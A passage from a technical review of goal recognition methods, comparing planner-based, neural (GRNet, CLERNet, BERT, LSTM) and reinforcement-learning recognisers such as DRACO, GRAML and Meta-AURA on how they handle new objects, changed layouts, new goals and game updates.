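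A 23rd block adds 90 actions and 46 facts. GRNet has no embedding for these actions and no output units for these facts. Chiari and colleagues state this limit themselves, and LGR doesn't share it, since it works from whatever model it receives. (Language models read object names as ordinary text, so they have no fixed list of actions either.)

An operator could leave out the unknown actions and facts, but the effect would depend on how much of the problem involves the new block. If a goal has ten facts and one of them mentions the new block, GRNet can still add up the other nine. The missing fact counts as zero, though, which puts every goal with the new block at a disadvantage. If the new object is a city that most of the traffic passes through, little would remain to score.

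The number of objects is a more serious limit than their names. According to Chiari's thesis, each Blocksworld problem has between 7 and 17 blocks, with names from the list of 22. A new block in a 17-block problem could take one of the five unused names, and since all blocks behave alike, the network should treat it like any other. Chiari and colleagues propose this kind of mapping as future work and call their preliminary results encouraging, but give no figures. Renaming is riskier where objects differ. If an airport always had the same connections during training, the network has learned those connections along with the name.

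One could also train for more blocks than necessary from the start. With 44 blocks, there would be 3,872 actions and 1,980 facts, about four times as many as with 22. The Satellite network handles more than 33,000 actions, so the number of actions alone need not be an obstacle, but the amount of training data might be. Trained on a fifth of its 55,000 examples, the Satellite network was less than 40% accurate, even when it received 70% of the plan. Doubling the full training set brought only a small improvement.

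### A road network that GRNet never receives

GRNet also receives no description of the initial state. Chiari and colleagues count this as an advantage because the network still works when the initial state is unknown, but the omission becomes a weakness after an environment update.

In Driverlog, the roads between locations are part of the initial state. A drive from the warehouse to the market has the same name whether or not the road from the market to the harbour is open, so GRNet must give the same scores either way, like the recogniser without a map in the corridor example. LGR receives the roads as part of the model and can recompute its landmarks when a road opens or closes.

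Later systems from the same group at the University of Brescia do use the initial state, but in different ways. Serina and colleagues add it after their network, CLERNet, has produced its outputs, by giving an extra 0.1 to every fact that is true at the start and could be part of a goal. A further rule removes contradictions. If the network's confidence that the goal includes B on A becomes fairly high, the system erases the accumulated score for D on A, since only one block can be directly on A.

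With these additions and a new way of labelling the training data, CLERNet ranked the right goal first 59.8% of the time when checked after each action, compared with 57.1% for GRNet. On the stricter measure, CLERNet scored 56.0% and GRNet 50.9%. Adding only the initial state raised the first measure from 72.1% to 75.0% in Zenotravel but made almost no difference in Blocksworld. CLERNet ignores any fact that can't be part of a goal. A road's existence is never a driver's goal, so closing a road still doesn't change CLERNet's answer.

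*Goal Recognition with Deep Learning and Embedded Representation of State Traces*, by Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, replaced the action names with complete descriptions of the state at each observed moment. With a 30% sample, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 90.3% in Depots and from 77.0% to 95.2% in Zenotravel. A state contains far more information than an action, such as the location of every crate, including those the agent moved unobserved, but the observer must be able to see all of it. The study did not include Driverlog, so it does not show whether the model could make use of a changed road network. The model's inputs and outputs are also still tied to a fixed list of facts.

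### Splitting actions into words

Chiari's thesis has the most promising design for new objects. It uses BERT, a language model, and splits each action into its parts. "Stack block A on block B" becomes three tokens, one for the action and one for each block. In the thesis's Blocksworld example, 33 tokens are enough to write every action, fact and special marker. A 23rd block would add one token instead of 90 actions. Once the network had learned that token, it could apply what it had learned about stacking to the new block.

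The input begins with the initial state, so this network, unlike GRNet, could take account of the roads. Chiari first trained it to fill in missing tokens in between 154,000 and 252,000 plans per domain, and then trained it for goal recognition on a further 25,000 examples. These are its accuracies next to GRNet's on the same test problems:

| Domain | GRNet, 30% sample | BERT, 30% sample | GRNet, 50% sample | BERT, 50% sample |
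|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.4% | 56.3% | 71.1% | 78.1% |
| Depots | 59.8% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 89.3% |
| Driverlog | 65.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| Logistics | 68.8% | 66.8% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Satellite | 75.1% | 71.9% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
| Zenotravel | 76.9% | 81.1% | 89.2% | 96.6% |

With a 10% sample, BERT did slightly worse than GRNet on average. Its gains on larger samples could come from the initial state, the tokenization or the much greater number of training plans, and the thesis does not separate these causes. A simple check would be to change the roads in the input, keep the observed actions the same, and see whether the prediction changes when it should.

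But the test problems again contained no new objects. The list of tokens is fixed before training, and for goal recognition Chiari gave BERT the same kind of output layer as GRNet, with one unit per fact. A 23rd block would therefore need 46 new output units, which would have to be trained. A network that computed its score for "W on B" from the tokens "on", "W" and "B" would not need these extra units, but Chiari did not build one. Chiari lists handling new actions and facts as future work for all the systems in the thesis.

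### Retraining when something new appears

The Fast and Slow recogniser pairs GRNet's network with a planner and can retrain to handle new objects. It accepts the network's answer if the best goal is clearly ahead and the network has been reliable on the facts involved. Otherwise the planner solves the problem, and the system stores the resulting plans as training data. If the stored plans contain new actions or facts, the system trains a new network from scratch.

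The combined system works well when nothing new appears. In Depots with a 50% sample, the planner alone was right 94.2% of the time but took 4,330 seconds per problem. After training on 24,000 plans, the combined system was right 92.3% of the time and took 182 seconds.

Chiari did not test the procedure with new objects, but the results from earlier stages of training suggest what might happen. The memory holds at most 2,880 plans, so a new network would start with no more than that. In Depots, the network was right only 24.8% of the time after 6,000 plans, and the system left every problem to the planner. Adding a crate could therefore mean waiting more than an hour per problem again until thousands of new plans had accumulated. In Zenotravel, the network was right 87.8% of the time after 6,000 plans, so the interruption would probably be much shorter.

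An operator with a model of the domain can use a planner to generate training examples before new problems arrive, and Serina and colleagues report that training a network takes about an hour. Olivato, Chiari and colleagues (2025), in *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, reduced the number of examples that GRNet needs. They divided the error on each training example by the number of facts in its goal, so that examples with long goals no longer dominated the early stages of training. With 38,500 examples instead of 55,000, and a 50% sample of each plan, this change raised accuracy from 61.8% to 78.1% in Blocksworld and from 24.1% to 74.8% in Logistics. Gains in the other four domains ranged from about half a percentage point to five points. The 24.1% figure suggests that training in Logistics had failed without the change.

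### Five plans for the same goal

The choice of planner also affects the test problems because a planner, like the A* program on the StarCraft maps, may keep returning similar plans for the same goal. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the standard benchmarks contain too little variety because they all come from planners, including LPG and LAMA, that search in a similar way. Testing GRNet on LAMA's plans rules out mere memorization of patterns in LPG's plans, but it doesn't show how GRNet would do on very different plans. Chiari and colleagues also report no accuracy on new LPG plans, so we don't know how much accuracy GRNet loses when the planner changes.

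Abdelwahed and colleagues used SymK, a planner that can return several of the best plans for one goal, to generate five plans for each goal in an established benchmark. They then removed some of the actions from these plans at random. Their Version Coverage Score is the share of the five plans from which a recogniser identifies the goal. In one Blocksworld example with half of the actions removed, the recogniser identified the right tower from only one of the five plans, a score of 0.2.

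They tested a landmark-based recogniser of the same family as LGR. The table shows its precision, which is the share of the goals it selected that were right, when a goal counts as recognised only if the score reaches a required level:

| Actions observed | No plan required | At least 1 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
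| 50% | 91% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

In the first row, the fall from 57% to 13% is more meaningful than the fall from 81% to 13%. The 81% corresponds to a requirement of zero, which a recogniser meets even if it misses the goal in all five plans. Part of the fall from 57% to 13% would occur without any planner bias, since five successes are harder to achieve than one.

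The recogniser identified 45% of the goals from at least two plans and 22% from at least four. Together with the 57% identified from at least one plan and the 13% from all five, these figures imply that it succeeded on about a third of the plans. If its successes were spread evenly and independently over all the goals, it would identify 87% of them from at least one plan and only 0.4% from all five. The actual figures are much closer together. Some goals seem to be easy whichever plan the agent follows and others hard, so the choice of plan matters less than it appears from the table.

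Each of the five plans also lost different actions at random, and with only 10% left, a recogniser may fail because the informative actions were missing. With complete plans, the recogniser's precision hardly depended on the requirement. To separate the effect of the removed actions from that of the plan, one could draw five random samples from a single plan and compare the scores with those from five different plans.

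The choice of planner affects a learned recogniser through both the training data and the test plans. GRNet could learn that LPG tends to deliver a certain package first, and then infer the wrong goal for an agent that delivers it last. LGR avoids this risk because it computes landmarks from the model instead of learning from plans. But GRNet might also be more robust than LGR, because its training data include up to four different plans per problem and it can learn which actions matter in all of them. Its higher accuracy in the 2023 tests doesn't show which is more robust, because those tests did not group results by goal to check whether the same goal was recognised from one plan but not from another.

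Neither GRNet nor any of its successors has a published Version Coverage Score. The most useful comparison would be between a network trained on LPG's plans alone and one trained on the same number of plans from several planners, both tested on the five plans from SymK. Even this would be a mild test, because SymK returns the lowest-cost plans, and five of those may differ only in the order of two steps. As a next step, Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest using planners that deliberately produce dissimilar plans, which would come closer to the variety expected from people.

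## Player goal recognition when a game changes version

GRNet's training and test plans all came from planners. People playing a video game are less predictable, because they explore, change their minds and sometimes achieve a goal by accident. In the educational game *Crystal Island*, school students look for the source of an infection at an island research camp. They walk around the camp, talk to characters, read posters and test food in a laboratory. Researchers chose seven steps of the investigation as goals: speaking with each of five characters, testing the contaminated food and submitting a diagnosis. The game doesn't present these goals to the players.

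Min, Ha and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games*, trained a neural network on the logs of 137 students, who achieved 893 goals in total and took about 86 actions per goal. The researchers didn't know what the students intended at each moment, so they labelled every action with the goal the student achieved next. They removed the action that achieved each goal because it would have revealed the goal.

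The network received four facts about each action: its type (19 possibilities, such as talking or picking something up), its location (39 possibilities), the goals already achieved, and the story milestones reached, such as discussing the illness with the nurse. Adding the object or person involved in the action did not improve accuracy. With the last five actions as input, the network was right 62.3% of the time. An earlier method that combined hand-written rules with learned weights scored 48.4%, and always guessing the most common goal would score 26.6%.

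Min, Mott and colleagues switched to an LSTM in *Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016). Their follow-up, *Deep LSTM-Based Goal Recognition Models for Open-World Digital Games*, explains how it works. The network receives each action as ten whole numbers, three for the type, location and story state and seven for the goals achieved so far. It looks up each number in a table with 74 rows, one for every possible value. Each row contains 20 learned numbers, so an action becomes a list of 200 numbers. The LSTM processes the last ten actions in order, and a final layer gives a probability for each of the seven goals. The network's accuracy was 66.4%, and adding a second LSTM layer raised this to 67.7%.

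These figures come from tenfold cross-validation, in which the researchers divided the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. Baikadi (2014), in *Discovery-based Goal Recognition in Interactive Narrative Environments*, kept all of a student's actions in the same part, and the LSTM studies also split the data by player. The 66.4% is therefore a fair measure of accuracy on new players. But all the students attended one school and played the same version of the game. Min and colleagues describe their aim as accurate recognition "within a fixed virtual environment".

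### GOALIE's five measures

An average over all actions doesn't show how early a recogniser finds the right goal, or whether it then sticks with it. Min, Baikadi and colleagues (2016), in *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition*, therefore proposed a set of five measures called GOALIE. Each sequence in these definitions contains the actions between one achieved goal and the next:

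- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right.
- The convergence rate is the share of sequences in which the last prediction is right.
- The n-early convergence rate is the share in which the last n + 1 predictions are all right.
- The convergence point is how far into a sequence the recogniser settles on the right goal. It leaves out sequences in which the last prediction is wrong.
- The standardized convergence point includes those sequences and counts each as slightly more than 100%.

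The last measure matters after an update. Suppose a recogniser settles on easy goals after 20% of the sequence and on hard goals after 60%, and players achieve both equally often. Its convergence point is 40%. If an update makes the hard goals unrecognisable, they drop out of the calculation and the convergence point falls to 20%, which looks like an improvement. The standardized convergence point rises from 40% to about 60%, which correctly shows a loss.

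Min and colleagues applied GOALIE to the original game and to *Crystal Island: Uncharted Discovery*, in which younger students explore an island and complete quests about maps and landforms. These are the LSTM's results:

| | Original game | *Uncharted Discovery* |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 137 | 828 |
| Goals | 7 | 12 |
| Always guessing the most common goal | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| Accuracy | 66.4% | 35.3% |
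| Convergence rate | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| 1-early convergence rate | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Convergence point (lower is better) | 33.3% | 53.7% |
| Standardized convergence point (lower is better) | 53.2% | 75.6% |

Each network was trained and tested within a single game. The network for the original game could not run on the other one, which has 12 goals and needs a table of 239 rows. *Generalizability of Goal Recognition Models in Narrative-Centered Learning Environments* (Baikadi, Rowe and colleagues, 2014) also reports results on two games. According to Baikadi's dissertation, the method was applied to the second game by writing new rules and retraining the models on that game's data, so no trained model carried over.

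### Four updates to Crystal Island

*A Transfer Learning Method for Goal Recognition Exploiting Cross-Domain Spatial Features* gives game updates as a reason why recognisers need to generalise. It counts the *Crystal Island* LSTM among the networks that cannot, but its own experiments include no game update. The LSTM's inputs and outputs nevertheless suggest what different updates would do:

| Update | What breaks | What the logs would show |
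|---|---|---|
| New or renumbered location | The table of locations | Unknown codes, or errors around certain places |
| Moved character | The learned link between places and goals | Valid codes, but some goals confused with others |
| More expensive action | Learned habits about what players do first | A change in how often players take each action |
| New quest | The list of outputs | No correct predictions for the new goal |

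Renaming a location does no harm if its number stays the same. But if the game numbers locations alphabetically, adding one changes the number of every location after it. The network would then treat the laboratory as another place, without an error message. A new 40th location has no row of its own. If the table lists action types first, then locations, then story states, the new location could use the row for the first story state. A check for unknown codes would detect the new number but not the shifted ones.

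A change in a character's location is harder to notice. Suppose the cook moves from the dining hall to the living quarters. Every code in the log is still valid, but players who walk to the living quarters now often want to talk to the cook, and the network has learned to predict a different goal. The order in which players achieve goals may also change. In 2014, Min and colleagues noticed that players often achieved certain goals in quick succession, probably because the places were close together.

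The accuracy of the later LSTMs also seems to depend on where goals are on the map. It peaks about 20% of the way to a goal, then falls until about 40%. Min and colleagues suggest that players tend to pursue a goal near the last one, which helps prediction at first, and that their goals then become less clear as they cross the large outdoor area. Moving the cook would therefore probably reduce the accuracy of early predictions the most, and these are the most useful predictions for a game that adapts to the player.

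An update can discourage an action without moving anything in the game. Baikadi explains that asking patients what they ate reduces the number of items a player needs to test. If an update limited the number of laboratory tests, players would have more reason to ask patients before testing. A network trained on players who tested freely might wrongly predict from those questions that the player's next goal is a conversation.

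If an update adds a quest, the network will misclassify every action that leads to it, because it has no output for an eighth goal. If a tenth of all actions led to the new goal and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall from 66.4% to 59.7%. The cause might be hard to find in the logs. If the labelling program doesn't know the new goal either, it will label those actions with the next old goal the player achieves, and the new quest would appear only as unusually long and confusing sequences before the old goals.

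### Evidence from other predictions

No one appears to have published a test of whether a goal, plan or strategy recogniser trained on one version of a commercial game works on a later one. The closest test in goal recognition is Su and colleagues' experiment with swapped keys, which used a small grid. Researchers have tested other kinds of prediction across versions of commercial games, but their results are only indirect evidence about goal recognition.

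Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Meta*, predicted how many kills each team would make in professional matches of *Dota 2*, a game in which two teams of five choose from over 100 characters. They trained on versions 7.27 to 7.31 and tested on 7.32, which added a character, and 7.33, which added a new type of character. One network received the characters' identity numbers. Another received a description of their abilities, which the researchers had sorted into 68 groups. A character with two abilities from the first group and one from the third becomes a list that starts 2, 0, 1, so a new character needs no new input. All the networks also received the length of the match. The scores are AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction 1:

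| Input | New matches, old versions | Version 7.32 | Version 7.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match length only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Identity numbers | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Abilities | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The ability-based network kept its accuracy through both updates. Results from the network with identity numbers don't show how an update affects accuracy with such inputs, because that network was already at chance on the old versions. It usually predicted the same number of kills for both teams. The AUC of 0.85 is also hard to interpret, since AUC normally applies to yes-or-no predictions and the study doesn't explain how AUC was computed from numbers of kills.

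The idea could still help a goal recogniser, though nobody seems to have tried this. Each location in *Crystal Island* could be represented by a description of the characters and equipment there instead of a number. Moving the cook would then change the input, and a new building with familiar contents would not need a new row.

The other evidence comes from a competition to predict which players would stop playing *Blade & Soul*, an online role-playing game. *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2018) describes two test sets, one from before and one from after the game changed from a monthly subscription to free play. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted leavers who left with the share of actual leavers the model identified. About 30% of the players left, so predicting that everyone would leave scores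 0.46.

The winning team scored 0.61 before the change and 0.63 after it, and none of the top seven teams did worse after it. Some lower-ranked teams did much worse, and the tenth-place team fell from 0.49 to 0.33. *The Winning Solution to the IEEE CIG 2017 Game Data Mining Competition* (2019) calls the winning models robust to changing conditions. However, the winners used a different model for each test set. The rules also let teams use the unlabeled test data, and the winners chose inputs whose distribution was similar across the datasets. Their result shows that a team can prepare for a change when it already has data from after the change, but an operator doesn't have that data on the day of an update.

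In a follow-up experiment closer to an operator's situation, Lee and colleagues trained five standard models on data from November 2017. The average F1 score was about 0.45 on other players from the same month. On players from January 2018, the scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.3, a drop that cross-validation within November would not have revealed. The researchers don't report what had changed in the game, so the drop could come from new content, the season or the players themselves.

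### New rules and new habits

An update changes the rules immediately, but players may take weeks to adapt. *Off The Beaten Lane* (2017), a paper on AI problems in games like *Dota 2*, describes how a better item can make one character stronger, so more players choose that character, and a second character who is good at fighting the first becomes more valuable. A recogniser could therefore work well in the first week after an update and poorly in the sixth, even though the rules are the same.

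A method that *Off The Beaten Lane* proposes for assessing updates could be used to estimate the effect of the rules alone. A simulator replays recorded matches with some of the new rules. Simple computer players take over once a match can no longer continue as recorded, for example because a character who died in the original survives. Until then, the players behave as they did in the recording, but under the new rules. After that, the results depend on how closely the computer players resemble people.

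Studying first-time players is another way to separate the two effects. The *Crystal Island* data exclude students who had played the game before. If a similar class played an updated version for the first time, a fall in accuracy could not come from experienced players changing their habits. In a commercial game, researchers could compare recognition accuracy for regular players in the first and sixth weeks after an update, using newcomers in the same weeks as a control. If accuracy fell only for the regulars, adaptation would be the likely cause.

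### When to retrain

Developers know when they release an update, so they don't need a statistical test to detect rule changes, but they do need one to detect gradual changes in how people play. Game logs are well suited to such a test because each goal a player achieves shows the correct answer for every prediction made since the previous goal.

A problem shows sooner when it affects more goals. With a convergence rate of 71%, the margin of error on 100 sequences is about ±9 percentage points, if the sequences are independent. A ten-point fall across all goals would begin to show after about 100 sequences, from 15 *Crystal Island* players. If the problem affects only conversations with the cook, detecting it would take at least 100 players, because each player achieves that goal only once.

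There is little evidence on how often to retrain a goal recogniser. The evaluation with the extended GRACE program found that a few well-planned adaptations could be enough, but it did not use updates to a commercial game.

Retraining can start from the old network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a network that plays the game and had to be adapted to changes about every two weeks. Its developers converted the old network to fit each new version without losing skill, then continued training. They switched versions eight days before a match against the world champions, which was too little time to train a new network. For the *Crystal Island* LSTM, a similar conversion would add a table row for a new location or an output for a new quest and keep the other weights.

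A network that plays the game can produce its own training data as soon as a new version is available, but training data for a goal recogniser only becomes available once people have played that version. Players will still be experimenting at first, so a recogniser retrained in the first week may need retraining again once they settle into new habits.

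## Recognisers built from learned policies: new goals and new layouts

Some researchers avoid waiting for new player data by building recognisers from programs trained in a simulator. A program learns how to reach each candidate goal, and the recogniser chooses the goal for which the program's actions would best match the observed agent's. Nobody has to collect labelled paths, but a new goal or a moved wall requires more training. Most of the work since 2024 has tried to shorten this extra training.

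### One policy for each goal

The program learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually changing its policy to earn more reward. To prepare a recogniser, researchers reward the program for reaching goal A, store the resulting policy, and start again for goal B.

Leonardo Amado, Reuth Mirsky and Felipe Meneguzzi introduced the first recogniser of this kind, GRAQL, in 2022. It keeps one table per goal, with an entry for every action in every state. The entry estimates how much reward the program can still expect after taking that action, and the program corrects it after every practice move:

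new entry = old entry + α × (reward + γ × highest entry in the next state − old entry)

Here α sets the size of each correction, and γ is a discount factor, as in value iteration. Unlike value iteration, this rule works without a map, using only experience from moving around. GRAQL turns the finished table into a policy by giving higher probabilities to actions with higher entries.

A table only works if someone can list all the states. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, replaced the tables with neural networks, so that the method also works for a robot arm that can be in any position. Their recogniser, DRACO, trains two networks for each goal. One is the policy, and the other estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. To score a goal, DRACO goes through the observed states, samples an action from the goal's policy in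 each, and measures how far it is from what the agent did:

distance = average of |observed action − action sampled from the goal's policy|

The recogniser chooses the goal with the smallest distance. The policies don't have to be perfect. Nageris and colleagues point out that it is enough for the policy for goal A to resemble an agent heading for A more than an agent heading for any other goal.

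They tested DRACO in MiniGrid, a simulator of small grid worlds, against GRAQL and the planner-based method of Ramírez and Geffner. These are the F-scores with a 10% sample of the path, for ten problems of each kind:

| Problem | DRACO | GRAQL | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, open grid | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Three goals, open grid | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Three goals, with lava to avoid | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

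The planner's 0.67 is better than it looks. It included the right goal every time but also included the wrong one, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F-score of 0.67. A tie may well have been the correct answer. On the open grids, an agent can take up to six of its nine steps before an observer who knows only the shortest routes can tell the goals apart, and a 10% sample of nine steps is about one step. DRACO's perfect score suggests that its policies share some route habits with the observed agents, which had also learned by reinforcement learning, though with a different algorithm. (The six steps are a worst case, so the agents may also have taken less ambiguous routes.)

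The planner did best on the only grid with obstacles, both here and with a 30% sample. It had a complete model of the grid, while DRACO worked from images.

### After a wall moves or a goal appears

In the earlier example, a corridor leads to goal A, with a side passage to goal B after two steps. The agent walks four steps down the corridor. Suppose each stored policy gives its preferred step a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other three directions. Both policies prefer the first two steps. B's policy turns off at the side passage and turns back beyond it, so only A's policy prefers the third and fourth steps. Each of these steps multiplies the odds for A by 27, which takes them from even to 729 to 1.

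Now a wall closes the corridor just ahead of the agent, and the only way to A is the detour from the start. A policy trained to reach A on the new map would never enter the corridor, so all four of the agent's steps differ from that policy's choices. Two still differ from the choices of B's policy. The odds are now 729 to 1 for B, but a recogniser with the old policies would still give odds of 729 to 1 for A.

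The odds are this extreme because of the 0.9, and with 0.7 they would be 49 to 1. In either case the stored policies strongly favour the wrong goal, and more observations of the same kind would make the odds more extreme.

In this example only A's policy is out of date. An operator who knows which corridor closed could keep B's policy and retrain only A's, whose route used the corridor. When a new goal is added, all the stored policies remain correct, but there is none for the new goal, so the recogniser assigns anyone heading there to an old goal.

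### Policies copied from demonstrations

*GRAIL* also keeps one policy per goal but learns it from recorded demonstrations. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a network learns to output the action the demonstrator took in each state. The recogniser then scores each goal by the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the observed ones. Two other versions also train the policy in the simulator until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.

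Copying demonstrations captures habits that reinforcement learning misses. In one MiniGrid test, the agent always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other, although a shortest route to either goal could start east. After seeing 20% to 40% of the path, every version of GRAIL, which copies demonstrations, identified the goal every time. GRAQL, which uses reinforcement learning, had an F-score between 0.3 and 0.5. However, the test paths followed the same scripted routes as the demonstrations, and people's habits are less consistent. When the demonstrators simply took shortest paths, GRAQL did slightly better with two goals (0.80 against 0.73 or less, after 10% of the path) and slightly worse with six (0.51 against 0.58 for the best version of GRAIL).

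In MiniGrid, behavioural cloning needed seven demonstrations per goal and about five seconds of training, compared with 300 seconds for a GRAQL table. After a wall moves, an operator could therefore update the affected policies quickly, without a simulator, once a few people had walked the new routes. The few-shot retraining of the StarCraft classifier used a similar number of paths. For the robot arm, however, behavioural cloning needed 150 demonstrations per goal, and none of the tests changed the environment.

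### Measuring the time to adapt

*ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) named the problem of changing goals Online Dynamic Goal Recognition. The environment stays the same, but new sets of candidate goals arrive over time, each replacing the last. After each set arrives, the recogniser observes paths and must choose a goal from that set for each path.

This order of events divides a recogniser's work into three periods, which can be timed separately. Domain learning happens before any goals are known, goal adaptation starts when a new set of goals arrives, and inference starts when there is a path to explain. Ramírez and Geffner's planner does all its computing during inference. GRAQL and DRACO do almost all of theirs during goal adaptation, which is the worst time if the goals change often, so a better design would do more of the work during domain learning.

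Shamir and colleagues did this by learning GRAQL-style tables for a few base goals and then blending them into a table for each new goal, which is quick because it needs no further training. They tested it on an empty grid, where a goal halfway between two base goals has values roughly halfway between theirs. Blending would probably work less well where values change abruptly from one cell to the next, as they can on either side of a wall.

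Adaptation times from different studies are hard to compare. Nageris and colleagues report an average training time of 13.5 minutes for DRACO on a graphics processor. *GRAML* reports that DRACO took ten hours to adapt to five goals in a parking simulator on an ordinary desktop processor. Training time can also vary widely between runs in the same study. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) trained a policy twice for the same goal in a four-room maze, changing only the random seed. One run succeeded within 300,000 steps, while the other was still performing poorly after two million. Training for a particular goal could therefore take many times longer than the average.

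### Comparing paths instead of training policies

GRAML avoids training a policy for each new goal by learning to predict whether two paths lead to the same goal. First it trains policies for a few base goals and uses them to generate many partial paths. It then pairs these paths and labels each pair 1 if both were heading for the same goal and 0 if not.

Two copies of an LSTM with identical weights process the two paths. Each produces a list of numbers, and the similarity of the paths is

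similarity = exp(−sum of the absolute differences between the two lists)

Training pushes this value towards 1 for two paths to the same goal and towards 0 for two paths to different goals. Suppose the observed path becomes the list (0.2, 0.9). If the example path for goal A becomes (0.3, 0.7), the differences add up to 0.3 and the similarity is 0.74. If the example path for goal B becomes (0.9, 0.1), the differences add up to 1.5 and the similarity is 0.22, so GRAML chooses A. Adding a goal C requires one example path to C and no further training.

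The environments in *GRAML* include a 13-by-13 grid with walls and a smaller one with lava, two mazes in which a ball rolls freely (PointMaze), the parking simulator and a robot arm. The new goals were not among the base goals, and each environment had about 200 test problems. These are the accuracies of GRAML and the recogniser it was up against. In the last two rows the rival is GC-DRACO, a variant of DRACO with a single policy that receives the goal as an input:

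| Environment and rival | First 30% of the path: GRAML | Rival | First 70%: GRAML | Rival | 30% sample: GRAML | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, GRAQL | 35% | 40% | 55% | 58% | 63% | 66% |
| PointMaze, DRACO | 51% | 50% | 83% | 82% | 75% | 81% |
| Parking, GC-DRACO | 43% | 42% | 76% | 54% | 84% | 55% |
| Robot arm, GC-DRACO | 45% | 35% | 82% | 79% | 83% | 82% |

In MiniGrid and PointMaze, GRAML's accuracy came within a few points of that of recognisers that had trained a policy for every new goal. The table again shows the benefit of sampling observations from the whole path, which raised GRAML's accuracy in MiniGrid from 35% to 63% with the same number of observations.

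The paper reports GRAML's adaptation time in MiniGrid and PointMaze as zero, but this leaves out the time needed to produce the example paths. In PointMaze, the paths came from another policy trained by reinforcement learning. If each new goal requires training a policy to produce an example, the total time may be no shorter than DRACO's. For the grids, a search program produced examples in about 75 seconds per goal, which is a fairer figure than zero. In a real building, a camera could supply the example by recording one person walking to the new goal.

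GRAML has not been tested on changed layouts, which the paper leaves for future work. If a new wall were added, the operator could record new examples for all the goals, and these would reflect the detour around it. It is unclear whether that would be enough. The LSTM learned to judge similarity from paths on the old map, where nobody took the detour, so the start of the detour may look like a path to a different goal.

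### One policy that takes the goal as input

Elhadad and colleagues call their general scheme AURA, and its version for new goals in a fixed environment GC-AURA (GC for "goal-conditioned"). GC-AURA has a single policy that takes the state and a goal and outputs an action suited to that goal. During training, the goal changes randomly between episodes. Given a new set of candidate goals, the recogniser runs the policy once with each goal and compares the results with the observed actions, as DRACO does. If the policy is weak for some goal, the operator can train it a little more for that goal and store the result for later.

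An experiment on the robot arm compared GC-AURA with DRACO, using observations of 10% of each movement and various amounts of noise. GC-AURA's shared policy took about 1,400 rounds of practice to learn the task, while each of DRACO's single-goal policies took about 400. If every round takes the same amount of computation, GC-AURA needs less in total from the fourth goal onwards. It was also more accurate. After 600 rounds it made no mistakes on 20 problems with four goals each, while DRACO still made some after 400 rounds per goal.

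The robot arm is an easy case for this approach because it has nothing to avoid. Moving towards the target works for almost any target, so a network that has learned to do this for some goals can do it for the rest. In a maze, however, two goals on either side of a wall can require opposite first steps.

Results in mazes are much worse. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, tested both recognisers on the start of each path and on the full path:

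| Environment | GC-AURA, first 30% | GC-AURA, full path | DRACO, first 30% | DRACO, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 87% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Parking | 53% | 53% | 100% | 95% |
| PointMaze, four rooms | 22% | 22% | 56% | 87% |
| PointMaze, one obstacle | 25% | 25% | 57% | 87% |

With about five candidate goals per problem, 22% is close to guessing. Strangely, the score stays the same even when the recogniser is given the whole path, including the arrival at the goal. The policy had probably not learned to use the goal in these mazes and behaved much the same for every candidate.

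Too little training may be the reason. The goal-conditioned policies in this comparison trained for one million steps. Elhadad and Mirsky needed about two million to train a good goal-conditioned policy in the four-room maze, with the help of a technique that treats a failed attempt as a success for the place the agent reached. They did not report recognition accuracy with that policy. So a shared policy can learn to navigate a maze, but there is still no evidence that GC-AURA recognises goals well in one.

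### A starting policy for new layouts

When the layout changes too, even a well-trained shared policy is out of date. Elhadad and colleagues define General Dynamic Goal Recognition to cover this case. The recogniser first learns the range of environments it may face. It then receives a series of problems, each with its own environment, candidate goals and observed path, and may carry over what it learns from one to the next.

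Their recogniser for this setting, Meta-AURA, uses meta-learning, which here means training a policy to be a good starting point for further training. The method, MAML, repeats four steps:

1. Pick several training environments, with different walls and goals.
2. Make a copy of the starting policy for each environment and train it there briefly.
3. Measure how well each copy now does.
4. Adjust the starting policy so that its copies would do better after the same brief training.

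The starting policy should learn quickly, even if it performs poorly before further training. If the goal is on the left in half of the mazes and on the right in the other half, a policy that always goes left succeeds half the time but may be slow to learn to go right. A policy that favours neither direction but can quickly learn either is a better start. For each new environment, Meta-AURA trains one copy of the starting policy per candidate goal. It then recognises goals as DRACO does, so the two methods differ only in how they obtain their policies.

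The researchers tested both on ten problems with two goals and ten with three, in each of two environments. "Rounds" are the rounds of practice for each new goal:

| Test | Meta-AURA | DRACO |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: rounds per goal | 100 | 350 |
| F-score, 10% observed, two goals | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F-score, 10% observed, three goals | 0.90 | 0.90 |
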